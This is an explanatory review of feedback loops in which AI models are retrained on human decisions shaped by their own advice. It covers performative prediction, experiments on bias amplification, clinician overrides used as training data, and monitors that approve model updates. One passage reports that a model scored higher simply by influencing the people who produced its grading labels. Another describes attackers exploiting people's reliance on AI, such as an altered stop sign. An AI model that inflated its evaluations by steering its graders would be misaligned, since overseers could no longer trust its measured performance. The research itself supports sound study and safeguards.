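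OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company did not specify whether that share included people without access to the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions shortly before the removal. Eight months later, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so they could run it themselves, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Developers can still use some versions, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

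## Models trained on decisions made with a model's help

In some systems, people's decisions become the training data, whereas ChatGPT's users only told OpenAI which answers they liked. For example, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis and enters her own, or a content moderator sees a suggested verdict and gives the final one. The company treats each final decision as the correct answer, or label, for that case and trains the next model to reproduce it. Because the earlier model's advice influenced the label, the next model partly learns from the earlier one.

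Whether models get better or worse over several such rounds depends on whether people improve on the advice or make it worse. The company may not notice a decline, because it often has no other record of what the right answers were.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The theory of such loops begins with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change which roads drivers take.

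Standard machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on which model is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

next model = the model with the lowest average error on the data that the current model produces.

At a stable point, retraining on the data the system now produces no longer changes its performance. Perdomo and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which retraining produces exactly the same model.

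A hypothetical example shows how a bank could reach such a point. Suppose that 10% of a group of applicants would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the actual risk through higher interest. A bank that predicts 10% will see 14% default. It retrains, predicts 14% and sees 15.6%, then retrains again, predicts 15.6% and sees 16.2%. The figures settle at about 16.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

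The bank's prediction is now accurate, but only because the bank has caused some of the defaults. If the bank measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the stable model has an average error of 0.139. A model that predicted no risk would have an average error of only 0.100, because the low interest rate would keep defaults at 10%. Retraining leads away from this better model, since a bank that started with it would see a 10% default rate and raise its prediction.

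Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model can differ in this way. They also prove when retraining is sure to settle. The condition is

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. (γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change.) For the bank, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.4, which is why each round shrinks the remaining distance to the stable point to 40% of what it was. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of actual risk, the predictions would keep climbing.

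An abrupt response to predictions can prevent retraining from settling. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers could produce a similar pattern if they all avoided a road whenever an app predicted a jam there, and all returned when it predicted light traffic.

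When the data respond only slightly to the model, every stable point is close to the best model. With a stronger response, this is no longer guaranteed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining still settles, but on the model with the highest error when each model is measured on the data it would itself produce. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data also converge to stability. In theory, then, many systems will settle, but this alone is not evidence that they have settled on a good model.

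### When people's decisions are the only labels

Unlike a bank, which eventually learns who defaulted, a company that predicts diagnoses may never learn which ones were right, because establishing the truth can take several specialists. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) adapt performative prediction to this situation in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. In their version, the model's predictions do not change the right answer. A patient has the same disease before and after the doctor reads the model's suggestion, but the doctor may record a different diagnosis.

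In each round, the model recommends a solution to a problem. A person sees both the problem and the recommendation, then submits a solution. The company trains the next model to match the submitted solutions and judges it by how closely it matches them.

To analyse what happens, Sühr and colleagues define the quality of a solution by how close it is to the right answer. The company cannot observe this quality, but it determines where the loop goes. For a model of a given quality, the average quality of the decisions that people make with its help is

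quality of people's decisions = quality of the model + δ.

The paper calls this relationship the collaborative characteristic function. If δ is positive, people improve on the advice. If it is negative, they would have done better to copy it. Sühr and colleagues first assume that the next model reproduces people's decisions perfectly, which gives the update from one round to the next:

quality of the next model = quality of the current model + δ.

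The loop reaches a stable point when δ is zero, or too small for the company to care about. If δ is never negative, quality never falls, and it eventually stops rising because it has a maximum and each improvement has a minimum size. If δ is never positive, then by the same argument quality declines until it reaches a stable point. In practice, people may improve some models' advice and worsen others'. There is still at least one stable point as long as δ changes smoothly with the model's quality. There may be several, in which case the first model's quality determines which one the company reaches.

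A stable point need not match the truth, because δ = 0 means only that people make the advice neither better nor worse on average. They may be accepting correct advice, accepting wrong advice because they cannot tell it is wrong, or introducing as many errors as they correct.

### Five rounds of retraining

This illustration, again with invented numbers, uses two groups of doctors. Doctors in group A correct much of the weak advice but add little to strong advice. They always close half the gap between the model's accuracy and 90%, so δ = 0.5 × (90 − model's accuracy). Doctors in group B accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice, which moves their accuracy halfway from the model's towards 70%, so δ = 0.5 × (70 − model's accuracy). Group A starts with a poor model and group B with a good one.

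| Round | Model for group A | Group A's decisions | Model for group B | Group B's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 89.1% | 71.3% | 70.6% |

Group A's doctors improve on the accuracy of the model's advice by 15 percentage points in round 1 but by only about one point in round 5. Accuracy approaches 90%, and further retraining would not raise it above that. Group B's model starts out as accurate as group A's can become, but it gets worse in every round.

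The company would see no difference between the two groups. Each new model reproduces the latest decisions perfectly, so it scores 100% against its labels in every round. The company would need evidence from outside the loop to discover that group B is declining. Sühr and colleagues suggest having external experts verify diagnoses, or following up patients. They say a company should, at a minimum, train only on decisions it has good reason to trust.

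Real models copy people imperfectly. Suppose each new model for group A reaches only 95% of the accuracy of the decisions it learned from. The model then settles at about 81% instead of 90%, and the doctors at about 86%. The doctors still add more than four points in each round, but imperfect copying loses the same amount. Training can also produce a model that is better than its labels, for example by averaging out different doctors' random mistakes, which raises the stable point. The paper's appendix allows for both.

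### The knapsack experiment

Measuring δ requires a task with known right answers, so Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem. A participant sees 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. People find this hard, but a computer can calculate the best selection exactly. The researchers scored each solution's value as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random until the bag is full scores about 60%.

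The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK and gave them three minutes for each of ten problems. They excluded people who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289 for analysis. Some participants worked without advice. Others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores were 72%, 80%, 84%, 88%, 90% and 92%.

People advised by the weakest model scored 89.4% on average, about 17.5 percentage points more than the model itself. With the best model they scored 92.6%, only 0.5 points more than the model, a difference that could easily be chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore treat 92% as an approximate stable point. They conclude that a company could start with any model in the tested range and reach about 92%, slightly above what people achieve alone, after some rounds of retraining.

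Participants seem to have improved so much on weak advice mostly by solving the problems themselves. Those with the weakest model did about as well as participants without any advice, who scored 90.9%, or slightly worse. This is encouraging for the loop, because a bad first model will not easily make people worse at a task they can do without help. It may not hold for tasks that people find harder to do alone or where they cannot recognise bad advice.

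Many participants also submitted a solution worse than the model's recommendation, even though the screen showed the values of both. As the models improved, participants followed their recommendations more often, but when they did not, they were much more likely to submit something worse. If the software had automatically chosen the better solution, both the results and the stable point would have been higher. This remedy would not be available for diagnoses, because doctors have no such values to compare.

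The position of the stable point also depends on how one measures quality. Sühr and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only perfect solutions, which people found about 20% of the time without advice. By this measure, participants improved significantly on even the best model, and there was no stable point in the range tested. A loop can therefore appear settled by one measure while still improving by another.

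**Payment.** Bonuses for accuracy, which a company might offer in the hope of getting better labels, made no statistically significant difference to the scores of participants who worked without advice. All participants received £2 if they averaged at least 70%. The researchers randomly assigned some of those without advice to earn a further 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above that, and others to receive no bonus. Average scores were 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one. A quiz to make sure that participants understood the 10-pence bonus made no significant difference either.

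This result covers a narrow range of payments. Participants earned more than the UK minimum wage on average, and most reported working hard, so they may have had little extra effort to give. The researchers also varied the bonus only for people without advice, so they did not test whether money would make people more careful when comparing their own solution with the model's.

The researchers measured how people respond to models of different quality, but they never retrained a model on those people's answers and gave it to the next group. To save money and avoid running the study in successive rounds, they trained all six models on optimal solutions. They therefore inferred the path to 92% by joining six separate measurements with straight lines.

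Models trained on people's decisions might produce different results from the models in the experiment. Two models with the same average score can make different kinds of mistakes, and Sühr and colleagues point out that people may react differently to them. A model trained on people's packings would probably make mistakes that look natural to people, who might then correct fewer of them. The researchers later trained models on the participants' answers, and these models' scores covered a wide range that included those of the six models in the experiment. But they did not test how people would respond to the new models. To make the better models good enough, they had also sorted the items by value per unit of weight, which they say a company in the medical example could not have done.

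### Small biases that a model amplifies

Average quality can hide a systematic error. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a loop in which people's mistakes leaned slightly in one direction. In their first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

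The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as sadder. The same kind of model had almost no bias when trained on the correct answers, so the method itself did not cause the bias towards sadness.

The amplification came from noise in the labels. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly, so the labels gave the model little reliable information about many of them. If a label is unpredictable but is "sad" 53% of the time, a model that always answers "sad" will match 53% of labels. One that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match only about 50% (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.502), so training favours the first strategy. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained one model on nearly correct labels with a 3-point bias, and another on random labels with the same bias. The first model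 reproduced the bias exactly, while the second classified every set as sadder.

A company that tracked only accuracy could have missed the bias. The model trained on people's judgements was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it learned from, but its bias was 15 points instead of 3.

Next, new participants worked with the biased model. They first judged 150 sets alone and, after some practice, showed no overall bias. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had begun to apply its bias to new faces rather than only copying its answers.

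Glickman and Sharot compared this with three other groups of 50. Some participants saw answers from people who had studied the original participants' judgements. The researchers misled others about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
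| Model | It was an AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Model | It was a person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | It was an AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | They were people | No significant change over time | No significant change over time | 11.3% |

The AI label had a large effect on whether participants gave way. They changed about 32% of their answers after disagreeing with a supposed AI, whether a person or a model had produced its answers. Learning the bias depended on both the label and the answers. The model's answers were more biased and more consistent than people's, which makes a pattern easier to learn. Glickman and Sharot say such learning can be rational if someone has good reason to think the AI is better at the task.

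Two further experiments tested whether people pick up bias in other settings. In one, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the figure by about 25 points increased participants' overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with five blocks, the average increase was about 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured the two influences as equally large.

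The other experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of financial managers. Participants had to choose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing any of the generated images and 38% of the time afterwards. There was no such increase in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

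The first experiment covered more of the loop than Sühr and colleagues' study did, because a model learned from real people's decisions and then changed other people's decisions. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the last group's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe, in which small errors keep growing, is a prediction about later rounds. The other two experiments tested only a system's influence on people, because the dot algorithms followed fixed rules and participants could not affect Stable Diffusion.

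A second round of training could increase the bias or reduce it. The last group's first answers were more biased than the original 53%, and their final answers, which a company would normally record, were probably closer still to the model's. A new model trained on those final answers could well be more biased than the first. But in the original group, who practised without advice, the bias fell from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 points in the later ones. If a company regularly collected decisions from experienced people working without the model, their labels could counteract the amplification.

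### How long the influence lasts

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias persists after people stop using the model. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, examined these later decisions. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples. They classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then another 25 alone. In earlier work by the same researchers, people kept making the AI's errors after its help ended, even though the samples were easy to classify and the errors were noticeable.

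The new experiments tested whether a warning would help. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, rather than right 80% of the time, made them less likely to follow its errors and acquire its bias, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, even participants who were warned made more errors with the AI than people who had never received its help. People could do this task well on their own, so the AI's help was of little use, and the result might differ for a harder task. A company that collects labels may not get independent decisions by hiding the advice for a few cases, because the effect lasts and someone who has worked with the model for months may still judge as it does.

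In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes, and participants' decisions moved towards whichever bias the recommendations contained. The researchers confirmed the result by repeating the experiment with twice as many people per group.

Good strategies can spread from machines to people too. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared human-only populations with populations that also included machines, over several generations of participants. The two performed equally well at first, but populations with machines earned more in each of the next four generations. This is one of the few experiments to follow such an influence through several rounds, but it tested only whether a strategy survives as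 it passes between people, not whether retraining a model on their decisions would preserve it.

Some decisions may be hard for any adviser to shift. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, and the researchers told everyone truthfully which it was. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave, compared with a group who received no advice. This does not conflict with Glickman and Sharot's result, because these participants had one conversation about their own money and values, while Glickman and Sharot's participants saw 300 answers to questions about what was in front of them. Together, the results suggest that the loop is stronger where people make many similar judgements and are unsure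 of each one, as in much data labelling.

### Labels that flatter the model

Advice can also distort the tests a company uses to judge its model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people choose themes from a fixed list to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three chose. Some participants worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

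The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People with suggestions also chose the model's themes significantly more often. When the researchers then used these labels as the correct answers for grading the model, its score rose significantly, although the model had not changed. This shows that a model can score higher by influencing the people who produce the labels used to grade it. The experiment cannot show whether the labels became worse, because such subjective themes often have no single right answer.

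The two groups of doctors above illustrate that agreement between a model and people who saw its advice is poor evidence of the model's quality, and Schroeder and colleagues demonstrated this directly. Hospitals have the same problem when they judge or retrain a model using diagnoses that doctors made with its advice on the screen.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) discusses how to avoid this when people help build an AI that grades other systems' answers. A person who only checks the AI's proposed grades is prone to automation bias, and training on the approved grades compounds the errors. People who grade without seeing the AI's proposals avoid that influence, but they get no help, and their standards may shift as they work. The paper therefore recommends that people first decide what a good answer must contain, and that the AI then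 apply their criteria to many answers.

Independent labels are expensive, but a company needs few of them to detect a serious decline. In the invented example, suppose that after many rounds of retraining, experts who had never seen the model's advice rechecked 200 recent diagnoses from each group of doctors. They would find about 180 correct in group A and about 140 in group B, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

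## Clinicians' overrides as training data

Hiring independent experts to recheck diagnoses is expensive, but medical software already collects an expert judgement whenever a clinician rejects its advice. Studies have found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Researchers usually treat this as a sign that the alerts are failing. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an override as a preference signal, which is evidence that a clinician considered one action better than another for a particular patient. The paper proposes training medical AI on these signals, much as chatbot companies train models on users' ratings.

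The proposal is for long-term illnesses such as heart failure and diabetes. Clinicians make similar decisions about the same patients for years, and the software can later get data on how those patients fared.

### What the system would record

In the paper's main example, a primary care clinician is treating a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The system would record the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, who the clinician was and how the organisation gets paid. Later it would add the outcome, such as whether the patient was admitted to hospital within 90 days.

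When a clinician rejects a recommendation, it is important to record what they chose instead, because the rejection alone does not show what they preferred. A modification is even more informative. If the clinician prescribes the same drug at a lower dose, the recommendation was nearly right, and the change also shows which way to adjust it.

### Why overrides and acceptances are ambiguous

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by their cause, because each cause calls for a different change to the system.

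| Cause of the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medicine | The information it holds about patients |
| The clinician disagrees on the same information | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Its estimate of how good the recommendation is |
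| Practical obstacles | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| A local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its information about the organisation |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians do not label their overrides by cause, so the software has to infer the cause from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, their colleagues' behaviour and any reason they select from a menu. "Patient preference" could be one of the reasons on the menu, but the software has no separate category for it. If the software mistook a patient's refusal for the clinician's medical judgement, it would learn that the treatment was worse than it is.

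Under fee-for-service, where an organisation earns money for each appointment, a referral brings in revenue and spares the clinician some risk. Singh and colleagues doubt that clinicians weigh this up for each patient. They think payment shapes habits more slowly, through what an organisation trains and equips its staff to do. An expert who could easily start the drug may refer patients because everyone else in the organisation does.

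Acceptance is ambiguous too. One clinician in the paper accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Suppose that 80% of recommendations are right, and that she accepts 96% of the right ones and 91% of the wrong ones. Her acceptance then raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 80% to only 81%. If a more careful colleague accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, his acceptance raises it to 93%. A system that counts both clinicians' acceptances equally will give too much weight to her habitual ones.

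### Weighting clinicians and checking outcomes

From these records, the system trains a reward model, which estimates the value of each possible action for a given patient. The model assumes that

P(clinician prefers the alternative) = σ(β × (value of alternative − value of recommendation)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is 50%. The larger β is, the more reliably the clinician picks the better action. Singh and colleagues set

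β = β₀ + β₁κ,

where κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. They also use β as the weight of the clinician's response in training.

The weights are meant to prevent what the paper calls suppression bias. Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients because they are unsure how to start the drug, while the other 15 accept the recommendation to start it. With equal weights, the system learns that the drug is the worse choice and stops recommending it. The paper gives the unsure clinicians a capability of about 0.2. According to the paper, the weighting should reverse this result, but it gives no values for β₀ and β₁. Suppose the other 15 have a capability of 0.9. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.9, the overrides have a total weight of 9.8 and the acceptances 13.7, so the system keeps the recommendation. If both are 0.5, the totals are 21 and 14.3, and the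 system still drops a good recommendation. In this example, the system keeps the recommendation only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

Estimating clinicians' capability is harder. The system starts from credentials and experience, then rates clinicians by how well the reward model predicts their choices, retrains the reward model with the new ratings, and repeats. But if the reward model has already learned to favour referral, it will better predict the choices of clinicians who refer, and their ratings will rise. A clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation is also easy to predict. In the first four to eight weeks, all overrides count equally, so an unsure majority could push the model in the wrong direction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the process could settle on clinicians' shared bias instead of patients' benefit.

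As a safeguard, the developers keep outcomes out of this training and use them as an outside check. If the actions the finished model favours are associated with worse outcomes in a separate set of cases, they reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

This check can also mislead. Suppose clinicians refer their sickest patients, and referral cuts those patients' risk of hospital admission from 40% to 30%. If only 15% of the healthier patients go into hospital, referral looks harmful although it helped. Statistical methods can adjust for how ill patients were, but only as far as the records show it. Patients also change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and records often miss a slow decline. For this reason, the paper calls expertise in causal inference a requirement.

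The idea came from work on a live system, but the paper reports no test of whether the method improves recommendations or patients' health. It describes validation as "underway".

### Recommendations that disappear

Suppression bias is especially hard to undo because once the system stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can neither accept nor override it, so no later response can reveal that it was right. Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem". Cursor's editor has the same problem with code suggestions it withholds, but in a clinical system patients may miss care they need.

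In the paper's example, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 patients a year meet the conditions for a referral suggestion and 2,000 of them need a cardiologist. Clinicians who see the suggestion refer half of those 2,000 and 5% of the other 8,000. Without the suggestion, they refer only 10% of the patients who need a cardiologist and none of the others. Of the patients who need a cardiologist, 20% go into hospital within six months if referred and 50% if not. The rate for the other patients is 5%.

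| Per year | Suggestion always shown | Never shown | Shown in a random 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides | 8,600 | 0 | 430 |
| Needed referrals | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 400 | 0 | 20 |
| Patients who go into hospital | 1,100 | 1,340 | 1,328 |

Clinicians override the suggestion 86% of the time, so a system that learns from overrides stops making it. Overrides then fall to zero, which looks like an improvement, but 240 more patients a year are admitted to hospital.

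Showing the suggestion in a random 5% of cases would not help if the system used only clinicians' responses, because they would still override it 86% of the time. Hospital admissions would be more useful evidence because the cases are chosen at random, so any difference in admissions comes from either the suggestion or chance. In the first year, 55 of the 500 patients whose clinicians saw the suggestion would be admitted, compared with 67 at the rate for everyone else, a gap that could still be due to chance. After three years, the figures would be 165 and 201, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

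The test's direct burden is small, at 430 dismissed suggestions and 20 unnecessary referrals a year. Waiting three years for the answer does far more harm. If the organisation showed the suggestion in 20% of cases, it would have about equally strong evidence after one year, during which clinicians would dismiss 1,720 suggestions and make 80 unnecessary referrals. If it then restored the suggestion for everyone, about 490 fewer patients would go into hospital over the three years than with the slower test.

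In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) argue that clinics would not accept randomisation, because clinicians may lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently. A hospital group could instead randomise whole clinics and tell staff about the test, but the test would then need more patients.

Singh and colleagues also suggest auditing the system against medical guidelines and tracking what it has stopped recommending. An audit can be faster than a randomised test. If independent cardiologists reviewed 200 random cases in which the system had made no suggestion, they would find about 40 patients who needed a referral. They could not tell from this how many clinicians would act on the suggestion if the system started making it again.

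### How advice changes the record

Even a complete log of clinicians' responses may not contain their independent opinions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

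In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line after starting on the other. Following the AI corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The experts' mean error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Both results are possible because a small shift near the line can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

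If a hospital kept only the final answers, those 38 errors would enter the training data as cases where an expert agreed with the model. If it also kept the first answers, reviewers could see all 67 changes and check them.

The 38 cases make up 7% of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share must be higher among cases where it was wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts might have changed their answers anyway. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common (there were 19 in each condition), but the final answers in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

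Advice can also affect what clinicians leave out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 clinicians who marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched them to standard labels. When the software had already filled in some of the terms, the clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they accepted some passages that should not have been marked and added fewer terms of their own. They believed they had been thorough, and an override log cannot record the terms they left out.

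### Outcomes that depend on the model's advice

Checking a model against patients' outcomes avoids these problems only if the model's advice does not affect those outcomes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a case where it does. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Clinicians therefore give palliative care, which relieves symptoms but does not treat the illness, and the patient dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, and the next model learns from it.

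The simulation used about 31,000 real intensive-care records. The researchers trained the first model on 1996–1998 data to predict death within 48 hours, then updated it each year and tested it on the next year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true.

The results depended heavily on how readily the model predicted death. With a threshold chosen to maximise a standard accuracy measure, the model wrongly predicted death for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A more cautious threshold lowered this false-positive rate to 9% and led to better models on average after 2002. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model's influence, the first update would contain 171 false deaths at the 19% rate, more than the 100 real ones, and 81 at the 9% rate.

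Removing the false labels afterwards was difficult. On the intensive-care data, the best method was to discard every patient the model had predicted would die, which also removed the deaths it had predicted correctly. The researchers also tried to pick out individual false labels in a set of credit records, but none of their methods did better than chance.

Common tests can miss the damage from this feedback. In their 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues found that the false-positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed stable. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. If the model raises everyone's estimated risk by the same amount, the order of patients and the AUC stay the same, but more patients cross the threshold for a positive prediction. A model updated every year did better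 than one that was never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

Before introducing a model, hospitals often run a silent trial, in which clinicians do not see its predictions. Such a trial cannot detect this problem because hidden predictions cannot affect care. Adam and colleagues suggest measuring how far the model influences clinicians by recording their opinions just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random share of patients. Developers could then leave unreliable predictions out of the training data.

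Real hospitals are unlikely to match the worst case, since clinicians do not follow every prediction and a patient who gets palliative care by mistake may survive. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020 when patients may deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians, reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and used the results to simulate retraining. The danger here came from correct alerts. If an alert leads to treatment that keeps a patient well, the record looks like a false alarm, and the next model may learn that similar patients are safe. They estimated that each retraining would reduce AUC by less than 2%, with the losses accumulating over repeated retraining.

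In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's real-world performance can get worse even when the method for fitting it to the data improves. The new model may fit the records very well, but those records describe patients whom the old model helped to protect.

### A monitor that does not learn from the same feedback

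Hospitals cannot avoid the problem by never updating their models, because performance can fall substantially when patients or their surroundings change and the training data go out of date (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026). Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, proposes making updates easy to undo and having a separate monitor approve each one.

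Zhu's proposal concerns software that outlines organs or tumours in medical images. When a clinician corrects an outline, the system makes a small, temporary update, and a monitor checks the result. Developers calibrate the monitor on separate data and keep its settings fixed, so a mistaken correction cannot also lower the standard for accepting the update. If the monitor rejects the update, the system returns to its previous state and either asks the clinician another question or hands over the case.

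A second safeguard limits which corrections affect later patients. If several clinicians independently make the same kind of correction in similar cases, it can enter a shared memory. If one clinician keeps making a correction that others don't, it affects only that person's outlines. A correction made only once stops applying when the case ends.

The proposal contains no new data, and Zhu does not claim that it extends to diagnosis. Applied to overrides, the monitor could work well against disappearing recommendations. A hospital could keep a fixed set of 200 past cases that independent cardiologists judged to need a referral. If the current model recommends referral for 180 of them and an update would do so for only 20, the monitor should reject the update. This works only if the set includes such cases and the cardiologists had not seen the model's advice. The shared memory offers less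 protection, because 35 clinicians avoiding the same drug would easily count as several people making the same correction.

Detecting gradual decline requires a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the monitor allows a loss of up to two percentage points, and each monthly update loses one. If the monitor compares each version with the one before, it approves every update and the model loses 12 points in a year, whereas if it compares each version with the original, it rejects the third update. Zhu's formula compares against the starting model, which is the safer choice. But a fixed monitor becomes outdated as treatments and patients change, and the hospital will eventually have to replace it using newly judged cases.

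Zhu wants developers to report how often the monitor undoes an update, because a monitor that never undoes any may not be working. A higher number can be misleading too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and the monitor rejects 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 good ones. It undoes 170 updates, more than half of them by mistake, and still lets 20 harmful ones through. Developers could measure both kinds of error by testing the monitor on updates they already know to be harmful or good.

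## A misleading assistant in a human-AI team

Even if nobody retrains a model, one bad output can affect later decisions by changing how readily people rely on the model's next outputs. Anyone who controls what an assistant tells people could exploit this without altering the model.

Security research rarely measures this effect, according to Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*. Much of that research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly changed to make a model fail. Some studies check whether these inputs also fool people, but they test the person and the model separately. Fan and colleagues object that such tests rely on the independence assumption.

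In one example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The attack fails if the driver notices that the car is not slowing down and brakes. But a driver whose car has handled hundreds of junctions well may no longer be watching. A test of the car's vision alone would not distinguish between these two drivers.

To find out how common such research is, Fan and colleagues searched a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 5,719 had at least one of 15 words such as "trust", "behavior" or "confidence" in their title or abstract. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the matches by hand. They judged that only nine papers, about 0.1% of the full list, dealt meaningfully with people. Four of the nine concerned trust in AI, three concerned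 ethics and two concerned how people perceive altered inputs. None fell under decision-making or human involvement in the system.

The software may have missed papers that used different wording. A list of security papers also leaves out much of the research on how people rely on automation, which Fan and colleagues review. The count is better evidence of a gap in security research than of a general lack of knowledge.

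### How one failure changes reliance

Fan and colleagues represent a person's reliance on an AI as a number. If it is at or above a threshold, the person adopts the AI's answer, and otherwise the person works out their own. After each task, the person scores the AI's performance, and the score changes their reliance:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest score.

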